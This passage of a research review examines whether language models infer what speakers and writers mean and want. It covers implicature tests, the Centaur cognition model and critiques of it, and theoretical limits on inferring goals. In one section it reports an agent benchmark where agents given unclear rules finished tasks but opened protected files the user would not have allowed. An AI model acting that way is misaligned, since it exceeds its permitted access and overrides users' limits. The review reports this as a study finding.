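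Models' errors were more often literal readings than people's errors were. On Chinese irony, literal readings made up 76 percent of models' errors, compared with 15 percent of people's. Prompting models to consider the speaker's mental state reduced the share of literal errors, but many of the remaining errors were other misreadings, which suggests that a model can notice that a remark isn't literal and still misunderstand it.

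### Can surface cues give the answer?

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, so a model may be able to find it without following the conversation. Some early results support this objection. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the sentences or words of each story, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks other than metaphor. The researchers did not test people on the shuffled stories, and people might also manage with some of them.

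The researchers also tested people and models on the speaker's words alone, without the stories. Accuracy fell most for irony, in both people and models, because "It is so pleasant here" could be sincere or sarcastic depending on whether people are fighting in the back seat. It fell much less for indirect requests, many of which are conventional. "I am getting cold" suggests a request even to someone who knows nothing about the room. A high score on indirect requests is therefore weaker evidence that a model has used the situation to infer what someone means than a high score on irony is.

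Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) also removed the speaker's words in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*. A listener who hears that "some places" charge a tax normally infers that not all do. Two models judged every such inference correctly without seeing the statement. To do this, they only had to consider "not all" statements plausible in general.

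A better control changes the right answer while keeping the familiar cue. In the same study, a speaker who had said "some" might add, "I think they all do that now", which cancels the implication that not all do. A model that relied only on what is usually true would not change its answer. Many models lowered the probability of the canceled belief, so they were using more than that. But in 50 excerpts from real telephone conversations, the best model both recognized the implication and responded to its cancellation only 40 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for GPT-5.4 and 72 percent for people.

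Part of that gap may come from the scoring. A model had to judge an implied belief more likely true than false, whereas people only had to rate it, on average, above their own typical rating. For example, one speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", which is supposed to imply that the family golfs there. A cautious model could call the implied belief false because nobody stated it.

Arai and Ren kept the question the same and varied the situation. For example, when a timid guest asks a host sitting by a drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?", the guest means "Please close the window." Each wrong option would be right in some other situation, so the wording of the question isn't enough to find the answer. On 400 difficult items, the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67 percent, and people averaged 88 percent. With five options, a model that ignored the situation should score about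 20 percent, so o3's score is good evidence that it used the situation. The size of the gap between o3 and people is less reliable, because the researchers selected the difficult items partly for disagreement between models and people, and they counted as correct whatever answer at least four out of five people had chosen.

The models' wrong answers on this test were often nonliteral interpretations. In one example, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself," a hidden meaning that the situation didn't support.

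### Requests that leave something out

An assistant faces a similar problem when a user doesn't say exactly what they want. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the background information or the rules ambiguous, or left them out. In one task, they replaced a request for the number of lines in a file with a request for a suitable summary. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version with four sets of software for using tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

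When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57 percentage points. When the rules were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that followed the rules fell by 73. The agents finished the work but did things the user would not have allowed, such as opening protected files.

Not all of this is a failure to infer what the user meant. No listener could tell that "a suitable summary" means a line count, so the sensible response is to ask. Nobody answered such questions in the experiment, so an agent that stopped to ask usually counted as not having finished. A rule against opening secret files is easier to guess, and a careful human assistant might follow it without being told. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete much of the unfinished work but prevent few of the violations. An agent that doesn't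 suspect there is a rule has no reason to ask about it.

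## A model trained to predict people's choices in experiments

People's choices depend on their goals as well as their beliefs, so a model that predicts choices well may have learned something about goals. The most ambitious attempt to build one is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz of Helmholtz Munich and about 40 other researchers tuned on records of psychology experiments. Centaur usually predicts people's next choice better than established cognitive models do. But critics found that it can still outperform those models when they remove or change the instructions that told people what to do.

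### Ten million choices as text

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, mostly on learning and decision-making. Each person's session is written out as text, for a total of about 254 million tokens. In one experiment, the text gives instructions to learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. For each round, it then describes a tree and records the key the participant pressed to accept or reject it and the points they earned.

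The base model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researchers left those parameters unchanged and added a small correction to the calculations in each layer:

**Y** = **XW** + α**XL**₁**L**₂

**X** is the input, **W** is one of Llama's matrices, and α sets the size of the correction. Training adjusts only **L**₁, which has eight columns, and **L**₂, which has eight rows. If **W** has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers, while **L**₁ and **L**₂ together contain 128,000. The new parameters amounted to 0.15 percent of Llama's. Training took about five days on one processor. It penalized errors in predicting people's responses but not errors in predicting the surrounding text.

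### New people, new stories and new tasks

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the average surprisal of people's responses in nats, where lower values mean better predictions. Guessing at random between two options would score 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
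|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Added third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. It outperformed them in all but one of the experiments compared.

The new cover story replaced the spaceships in the two-step task with magic carpets, and Centaur, which had trained on the spaceship version, still predicted people's choices well. In the spaceship version, which is the usual one, a player picks one of two ships, each of which usually flies to a different planet, and then picks an alien who may have treasure. Suppose a ship makes a rare flight to the other planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will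 take the same ship again, while one who plans will take the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet.

The third test added an option to a game with two slot machines. The cognitive model did badly, but its parameters came from the two-machine game. The researchers had kept logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur predicted people's responses on it better than Llama did, but typically gave them a probability of only about 0.19.

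Even without tuning, Llama predicted new participants' choices almost as well as the cognitive models did. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports results from tuning smaller models on Psych-101. A model with 14 billion parameters predicted choices about 0.08 nats better than one with 0.6 billion before tuning, but only 0.019 nats better afterward. So larger models predict these choices better, which isn't true of English reading times, but tuning on the experiments removes most of the difference. Size may matter more for unfamiliar tasks, since Binz and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur generalized less reliably.

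### A unified model of cognition?

Psychologists have long hoped for a single theory that covers memory, learning, planning and the rest of the mind. Binz and colleagues call a model that predicts behavior in any domain "an important step towards a unified theory of cognition", but they leave turning Centaur into such a theory to future research. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) report that a 2024 preprint went further, presenting Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition.

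Binz and colleagues also claim that tuning on choices made Centaur's internal representations more like human brain activity. Centaur's internal vectors consistently predicted fMRI scans of 94 people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. In a second test, on five people reading sentences, tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 (p = 0.045), and the improvement was not significant in any single layer.

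Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that a model's vectors could match the scans because both reflect the structure of the task, even if the model and the brain work differently. This problem affects all encoding studies. They also gave untuned language models a description of the two-step task and found that the models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. That comparison is rough, because they tested only 300 decisions per model and estimated the probabilities by sampling answers repeatedly.

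### Taking away the instructions

If Centaur predicts choices by working out what a person is trying to do, its predictions should be much worse without the instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested this on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each round. In another, they deleted everything except the sequence of choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to output "J" every time, regardless of the rest of the text.

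When the instructions were missing or replaced, Centaur still predicted the participants' original choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When it was given only the sequence of choices, it outperformed them on two. Its predictions were significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it made some use of the context. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last response.

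Xie and Zhu (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* by separating the task information from the history of choices. Centaur outperformed cognitive models even without a task description, but it did worse than those models on some other tasks when the history was removed.

The instruction to output "J" is a weaker test than it appears, because the text still included the participant's earlier choices, many of which were not "J". A reader who understood the instruction would soon conclude that the participant was ignoring it and go back to predicting from their past behavior. Liu and Ding scored choices throughout the session, so we can't tell from their result whether the model missed the instruction or sensibly discounted it. The condition with only the sequence of choices doesn't have this problem. There, Centaur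 outperformed the cognitive models on two tasks without any information about the task or the goal.

The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage. Researchers normally fit such a model to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for everybody. Centaur could adjust to an individual's habits using the earlier rounds, so some of its lead may come from that adjustment rather than from a better account of how people decide.

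### Playing without a human record

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave quite unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose someone chooses one of two slot machines for 50 rounds, notices the other now pays better, and chooses that one for the next 50. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a player who followed it would never switch machines.

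In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore had Centaur respond to its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a game like this one, Centaur was slower to change machines than a standard learning model, and in some runs it never changed. Untuned Llama's pattern of changing machines was closer to the learning model's, although Llama predicted that model's next choice less accurately than Centaur did. Tuning on human choices had apparently improved prediction but made the model's own play less adaptive. The comparison used simulated players rather than people.

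Their second test, the horizon task, used human data. The experimenter first dictates a participant's four choices between two slot machines. The participant then gets either one free choice or six. People with six are more willing to try the machine that looks worse, since they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur, which had been trained on this task, did not show this difference when it played the task itself.

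Binz and colleagues had reported more human-like play on the same task. Centaur's average reward was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored to a similar degree. But Binz and colleagues compared total reward and a single estimate of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often the model chose the better machine as the rounds went by. A model could match people on total reward and overall exploration even if its choices changed differently over the rounds.

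On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do. It kept using an old rule after the rule had changed, and it also abandoned rules that still worked.

### A predictor without human limits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur shares people's limitations. They found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. When they prompted it to respond quickly, it produced reaction times of one millisecond, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news story that Kritik Bakış reposted. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that even a model that passed such tests might explain nothing about cognition. Studying a digital clock, for example, tells you little about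 how an analog clock works, even though both show the same time.

Orr and colleagues also argue that established theories of cognition rule out some patterns of behavior, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, or memories becoming easier to recall as time passes. A transformer could learn either pattern if the training data contained it, so they describe Centaur as a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. Cotterell objected to surprisal theory on similar grounds, since any pattern of reading times can be fit by some language model.

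This argument works against the training method as a theory of the mind, but less well against Centaur itself. Once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions that experiments can show to be wrong, as several of these did. But it does not explain why people choose as they do.

### Using an imperfect simulator

Binz and colleagues did not respond when Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* The closest thing to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). Three of Centaur's creators, Akshay Jagadish, Eric Schulz and Thomas Griffiths, worked on it with Younes Strittmatter, who also worked on the critical study by Namazova and colleagues. The team accepts that Centaur departs from human behavior in places, but argues that it can still help researchers find theories that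 are true of people.

The researchers had AI agents propose theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings each. Over 25 rounds, the agents designed experiments to distinguish between two competing theories, used Centaur's choices as data, and rewrote whichever theory did worse. The researchers then tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with people. The better theory's predictions of the share of people who would choose a given product were typically off by about 14 percentage points. Two well-known rules did worse. Choosing the product that is better on the most reliable rating where the two differ was off by about 33 points, and choosing the product that wins on more ratings was off by about 40. Theories that the agents had developed from those same ten human experiments were off by about 13.

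Centaur was therefore accurate enough to distinguish good theories from bad ones on this task. But the task closely resembled one in Centaur's training data. Participants also got no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last, so the patterns over time that caused problems elsewhere could not arise. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when experiments move further from the training data or when the remaining theories make similar predictions.

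### Changing the goal

Liu and Ding's experiment suggests a general test of whether a model's predictions depend on what people are trying to do. Researchers would change a person's goal or instructions, leave everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes as people's behavior does:

model's change = P(choice | new goal, history) − P(choice | old goal, history)

people's change = share making the choice under the new goal − share under the old goal

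Suppose 80 percent of people accept a certain tree when their goal is to earn points, and 20 percent accept it when their goal is to lose points. A model predicts 78 percent for the first goal and 75 percent for the second. If researchers test only the first goal, the model looks excellent, even though its prediction drops by only 3 percentage points between the two goals while the actual rate drops by 60.

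Liu and Ding did not collect choices from people who had read the new instructions. It is fairly safe to assume that people told to always press "J" would do so. But most changes to instructions don't allow that assumption, and comparing the model with perfect obedience would be a mistake. When Bowers asked for faster responses, Centaur's answers did change with the instruction, but they were far faster than any person could manage.

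The history also has to fit both goals, or it will show which one the person had. The horizon task meets this requirement because the experimenter dictates the first four choices, so two people can have identical records and differ only in how many choices they have left. People choose differently in these two cases, and Centaur doesn't reproduce that difference. This is better evidence that its predictions fail to account for people's aims than its failure to follow an instruction that the record contradicts. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes a similar control for small language models, where only the opening instruction changes and the question stays the same.

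Changing the cover story can't replace this test, because players looking for treasure by magic carpet want the same thing as players in spaceships. A model could predict both groups well without taking their goal into account. Even a model that passed the test would have had the goal stated in its instructions. Inferring an unstated goal is harder, because many goals can lead to the same choices.

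## Inferring a writer's goals from a good predictor

The text given to Centaur usually stated what participants were supposed to aim for. Writers seldom state their goals, but those goals still affect which words they choose. A system that predicted text as well as possible would therefore have to use whatever the text reveals about its writer's goals. Training may never produce such a system, and even perfect prediction would not determine the writer's goals without some assumptions about how people reason.

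### An ideal predictor averages over goals

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes how people come to write what they write. A person has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. These lead to a communicative intention, something to convey to readers so that they will act in a way that helps bring about what the writer wants. The intention then leads to the words. A language model sees only the words, from huge numbers of people with different beliefs and desires. If text arises in this way, the best possible prediction of the next word is

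P(next word | text) = Σ P(goal | text) × P(next word | text, goal)

where the sum runs over all the goals the writer might have. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

P(goal | text) ∝ P(goal) × P(text | goal)

A goal gets more weight if it is common and if someone with it would have been likely to write the text so far. The same applies to the writer's beliefs.

Suppose a writer is equally likely to be trying to persuade or to inform. A persuader would write "obviously" as the next word with probability 0.04, and an informer with probability 0.01. Once "obviously" appears, persuading is four times as likely as informing, so the two goals have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If a persuader would then write "must" with probability 0.05 and an informer with probability 0.01, the ideal prediction for "must" is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.042. A model that still treated the two goals as equally likely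 would predict 0.03.

Whole sentences can be much stronger evidence about a writer. Andreas imagines a text that begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few writers have claimed that they are, so a model can't rely on having seen the sentence before. To continue the text plausibly, the model has to predict what else a person with this odd belief would think.

An ideal predictor that has to infer the writer's goal predicts the text almost as well as one that knows the goal from the start. If there are two equally likely goals, the first predictor gives the whole text at least half the probability that the second does, so its total surprisal is at most 1 bit higher, however long the text is.

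### A small average reward

When "must" does come next, the inference lowers its surprisal by ln(0.042/0.03), or 0.34 nats. But "must" comes next only 4.2 percent of the time. The rest of the time the inference does slight harm, because raising the probability of "must" lowers the probabilities of all the other words. If the other words keep their relative proportions, the average saving is

0.042 × ln(0.042/0.03) + 0.958 × ln(0.958/0.97) ≈ 0.002 nats

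This is the saving after "obviously", which appears only 2.5 percent of the time in this example. Averaged over every such point in a text, the saving is about 0.00006 nats.

Training does not separately reward a model for understanding the writer. Models tend to learn whatever lowers average surprisal most, such as common words and phrases, before they learn anything this subtle, so a small or briefly trained model may never learn to understand the writer.

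A model can also improve its predictions by the same amount without inferring a goal. If it learns only that "must" is more likely after "obviously", it will give "must" a probability of 0.042 without representing persuasion.

Representing the goal helps a predictor when many words are evidence of the goal and many words depend on it. Suppose 100 words suggest persuasion and another 100 become more likely when a writer is persuading. Learning how each word in the first group affects each word in the second would take 10,000 separate associations. A model that combined the evidence into one estimate of the goal would need only about 200 numbers, one for each word. Once that estimate is nearly certain, it reduces the average prediction loss by about 0.0075 nats wherever "must" has the probabilities in the example, or 7.5 nats over a thousand such points.

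We should therefore expect a model to learn to infer goals that are common and affect many words, such as selling, complaining or arguing, before goals that are unusual or hardly affect the wording. Maya's reason for not going shopping is of the second kind. If she would have written the same message whether she was saving money or waiting for a parcel, no predictor could tell from that message which was true. A later message about the delivery driver would make the parcel more likely.

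### Signs of the writer inside a predictor

Andreas tested part of this argument on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles without information about who had written them. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal activity at the fifth statement.

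If A and B are equally large and don't overlap, this is about as accurate as anyone could be. An author who believes everything has a 1 in 16 chance of picking all five statements from the same set, and would then look like someone who believes only that set. Since a third of the authors believe everything, even an ideal observer would be wrong about 2 percent of the time.

The network also used the information to generate articles. When Andreas started it in the average internal state for articles by A-type authors, 89 percent of the articles it generated contained only statements from A.

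These authors differ in their beliefs, but their only goal is to list them. As an example closer to inferring a goal, Andreas cites a 2017 study led by Alec Radford that trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training data did not include star ratings, but one of the network's 4,096 units came to indicate whether a review was favorable. On movie reviews, that unit alone distinguished positive from negative with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing it at a high or low value made the network generate favorable or unfavorable reviews, respectively. An intention to praise or criticize a product affects a large share of the words in a review, so a network should learn to detect this kind of intention first.

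*They Infer What You Meant* gives a subtler example: whether someone who sends a model their work wants recognition or criticism. The classifier that identified the person's goal in tuned models was almost as accurate on two base models, at 99 percent, so learning to predict text was enough to produce this information.

In those messages, the sender had said what they wanted in an earlier sentence, but in a harder version they only implied it. A sender who adds "it's a birthday present for my mom" probably wants appreciation, while one who adds "it's going in my portfolio" probably wants scrutiny. Classifiers identified the implied wish in six tuned models with 87 to 95 percent accuracy. A classifier that used only which words occurred reached 65 percent, so part of the accuracy may come from the associations of words like "birthday".

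On such evidence, Andreas argues only that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of what a writer believes, wants and intends, and that these representations affect what the models predict. He doesn't argue that a model has beliefs or goals of its own. We have no reason to expect a model trained on text by people who disagree to hold any one view.

### Recovering what a user wants

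A classifier can show that a model contains information about a goal, but not that the model can work out an unfamiliar preference from a few observations, as an ideal predictor would. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested this with a task and models from a study led by Linlu Qiu. In each of five rounds, a user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and always picks the flight with the highest

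value = Σ weight × feature

The model receives the user's earlier choices and recommends one of three new flights. If the user paid extra to avoid a stop, for example, weights that favor nonstop flights become more probable. There are at most 625 combinations of weights, so a simple program can calculate the probability of each after every choice and make the ideal recommendation.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared this program with three versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024. The original version agreed with the program about a third of the time, which is what guessing among three flights would achieve. A version tuned on the flights that users chose agreed 69 percent of the time, and one tuned on the program's own recommendations agreed 84 percent of the time.

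The original version's score is a reason not to assume that a good text predictor can infer any given preference. But a table of flight features is unlike most text, and the tuned versions show that the same network can learn to infer preferences from such tables.

Ordinary text prediction resembles tuning on real choices, because a text records what its writer did next rather than what a well-informed observer would have expected. With enough examples, such training should still teach a model the right probabilities, since those give the lowest average surprisal. In this experiment, tuning on real choices taught them less well than tuning on the program's recommendations, probably because a real choice often depends on preferences that earlier rounds have not revealed. When the model tuned on the recommendations made a mistake, it usually favored the program's second choice over its third,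 so even its errors reflected some knowledge of the user.

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) use a plan as the evidence instead of a series of choices. Most plans have many effects, and the person who made the plan wants only some of them. In the paper's example, a customer asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from a checking account and causes an overdraft.

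The researchers generated 500 planning problems of five kinds. In one problem about stacking blocks, a person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's grip, but tells the robot only about block 5. The model receives the rules of the task, the stated goal and the plan that the person expects the robot to follow, and must name every goal, including the unstated ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models with nearly complete results.

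| Type of problem | Hidden goals identified | All hidden goals identified, with nothing extra |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 44% | 27% |
| Making snacks | 52% | 25% |
| Driving deliveries | 66% | 45% |
| Operating rovers | 75% | 56% |
| Operating satellites | 55% | 15% |

The model often found some of what the person wanted but seldom all of it. Slightly rewording the prompt lowered the share of fully correct answers from 45 to 33 percent for deliveries and from 15 to 7 percent for satellites. None of the models asked the person a question without being told to. When the researchers told them to ask, and had another language model answer as the person, the models did much better on some types of problem.

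The goals in this experiment were randomly generated arrangements of blocks. A text predictor's main advantage ought to be its knowledge of what people usually want, which is of little use when goals are random, so the results may underestimate how well the same model would do with real people. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested models in conversation and found that they could generally uncover preferences a user had not stated, though their success varied widely between tasks.

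### Many goals fit the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even perfect prediction of a person's behavior would not be enough to infer their goals. They imagine an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. This observer would learn nothing from watching the person further, so better prediction can't reveal whatever the observer still doesn't know.

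They call whatever turns a person's goal into behavior a planner. It includes all the person's reasoning, good and bad. An explanation of the person is a pair, one planner and one goal, and it fits if

planner(goal) = behavior

For any behavior and any goal, some planner makes this equation true. Suppose Lena can have cake or fruit every evening and always chooses cake.

| What Lena wants | How she chooses | What she eats |
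|---|---|---|
| Cake | She takes what she wants most | Cake |
| Fruit | She takes what she wants least | Cake |
| Nothing in particular | She takes cake out of habit | Cake |
| To eat healthily | She gives in to temptation | Cake |

All four explanations predict Lena's behavior perfectly, but what would help her depends on which one is true. Someone who wanted to help her would bring cake if the first were true and keep it out of the house if the last were.

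More observation can rule out particular versions of these explanations. If Lena takes fruit whenever the cake is out of sight, she can't simply have a habit of taking cake. But someone who favors the habit explanation can change the habit to "cake if it is visible, otherwise fruit", and it will fit the observations again.

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity *K* of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone with a planner and a goal can work out the behavior by applying one to the other, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself:

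K(planner, goal) ≥ K(behavior) − c

where *c* is a small constant. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. A program that already describes everything Lena does needs only another line or two to say that she wants to do exactly those things, or that she wants nothing and does them anyway.

The temptation story has to specify much more, such as how strongly different foods tempt her and when she can resist. Real biases involve many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of their behavior would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

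We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the goal in any explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives, the behavior stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. In the table, these two changes turn a Lena who likes cake into one who prefers fruit and always takes what she wants least.

The proof requires a programming language that can express these reversals briefly, as ordinary ones can. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting examples, that the plausible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Even without that conjecture, the reversals show that simplicity doesn't single out the right goal.

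The same ambiguity affects the writers who use "obviously" and "must". An ideal predictor distinguishes two groups of writers with different habits. Suppose the group labeled persuaders in the example actually wants to inform, but wrongly believes that emphatic words make facts clearer. All the probabilities stay the same, including the 0.042 for "must", so perplexity can't show which description of these writers is correct.

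### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A model might still find the true cause of what it predicts, though nothing guarantees it. This is hard to check for human goals because nobody has a full list of them. It is easier to check for planetary orbits, where the cause is known. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else.

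Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It learned to predict where each planet would be next almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

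F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A model that had been using this law, or something equivalent, should have needed only a few examples. The transformer's predictions of force were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a simple model that had been given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

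A second experiment, using the board game Othello, is a closer parallel to writers and their goals. Networks trained on records of games almost always predicted a legal move. When the researchers also trained one of them to draw the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had kept the information needed to predict the next move but lost some of the rest. A text predictor could likewise fail to distinguish two goals that usually lead to the same next words.

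In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind the orbit result. One was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this imperfectly. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added noise to the positions during training to make the model less sensitive to its own small errors.

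Their model still did not settle on Newton's law when it was given 100 earlier positions. The researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When the model was given only two positions, they could read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to work out how a planet is moving and where gravity will take it next, but not enough to fit an ellipse reliably.

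The model that fitted ellipses also predicted future positions better, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. It predicted better even though it represented the cause less well. Similarly, a model that has learned how complaint letters usually unfold might predict one very well without representing what the writer wants.

The remedy that worked for planets is unlikely to work for writers, because a planet's last two positions contain everything relevant about its past, while the last two words of a letter reveal almost nothing about why somebody wrote it. But people often describe their goals, and language models can learn from those descriptions, whereas a model trained on planets' positions gets no description of gravity.

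Training on text about a cause doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and the force on it at 10 of 450 moments. They did not say that the numbers were forces. The models' training text would have included plenty about Newton's law, but most of their predictions for the other moments were poor.

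### Predicting people without being like them

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's author could choose two primes and multiply them. A model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far more difficult.

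The same asymmetry applies to mistakes. A person simply makes an error, whereas a predictor has to know the person well enough to expect it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who reproduces the mistakes of the person she plays, which doesn't show that she is prone to them herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if a system trained to predict human text came to think the way humans do.

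Yudkowsky agrees with Andreas that training requires a model to represent the thoughts behind the text, because those thoughts determine the next word. But he denies that a system which succeeds at this will resemble the people it predicts. Large models' predictions already differ from a human reader's in at least one way, because the models predict rare names that few readers would.

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader objected that brains also learn by predicting their sensory input. The reader argued that predicting this input perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly, so comparing the two tasks makes no sense unless we specify how well each must be done. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to rebut the narrower claim that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

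The same reader also objects that knowing what would minimize a model's errors tells us little about what a particular network will learn. This applies equally to Andreas's and Yudkowsky's arguments, because both describe an ideal predictor, while a real one has limited size, limited training and a particular design. The orbit model didn't learn Newton's law exactly, even though doing so would have slightly lowered its error.

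If Yudkowsky is right, a predictor can still infer what people want. A detective can work out a thief's plan without wishing to steal anything. But people often guess each other's goals by imagining what they themselves would want in the same situation, and a system that works very differently from a human mind may not be able to do this.

### How people narrow the possibilities

People cope with the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe whenever they work out what someone is trying to do. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes everyday social understanding as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a goal from behavior. Observers also tend to agree about what someone's goal is. For example, nearly everyone who knew that Lena had thrown out her cake tins in January would say that she is trying to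 eat less cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from behavior alone. The proof therefore shows that inferring goals takes more than accurate prediction and a preference for simple explanations, not that goals are unknowable.

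Text is a promising source of information about people's goals, because writers often explain what people want. A novelist writes that Lena ate the cake although she had sworn to give up sugar. A customer begins a letter by asking for a refund. A model trained on millions of such passages can learn which goals people attribute to one another and which mistakes they expect. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a system that uses what a user says to estimate how much they care about price, airline and other features of a flight. The system revises its estimate after each request and applies it to flights the user has not seen.

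A statement about a goal is itself behavior, so it doesn't prove that the writer has that goal. Somebody who writes "I want to lose weight" could in theory want to gain it and always say the opposite of what they want. To rule this out, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say about their goals. That assumption is reasonable for a recipe or a letter to the bank but poor for a scam, and it fails when people don't know their own motives.

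Assumptions about how people choose also narrow the field. A common one is that people choose better options more often but not always:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of option)

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. If Lena chooses cake on nine evenings out of ten, its value to her must exceed that of fruit by ln(9)/β, or about 2.2/β. This rules out a Lena who wants fruit and perversely takes cake, as well as one who wants nothing. Unfortunately, it also rules out the Lena who wants to eat healthily and gives in to temptation, because it treats mistakes as random and hers is systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which exactly this kind of error led to wrong conclusions about what people wanted. A better model would include temptation and would look for other evidence of it, such as the discarded cake tins.

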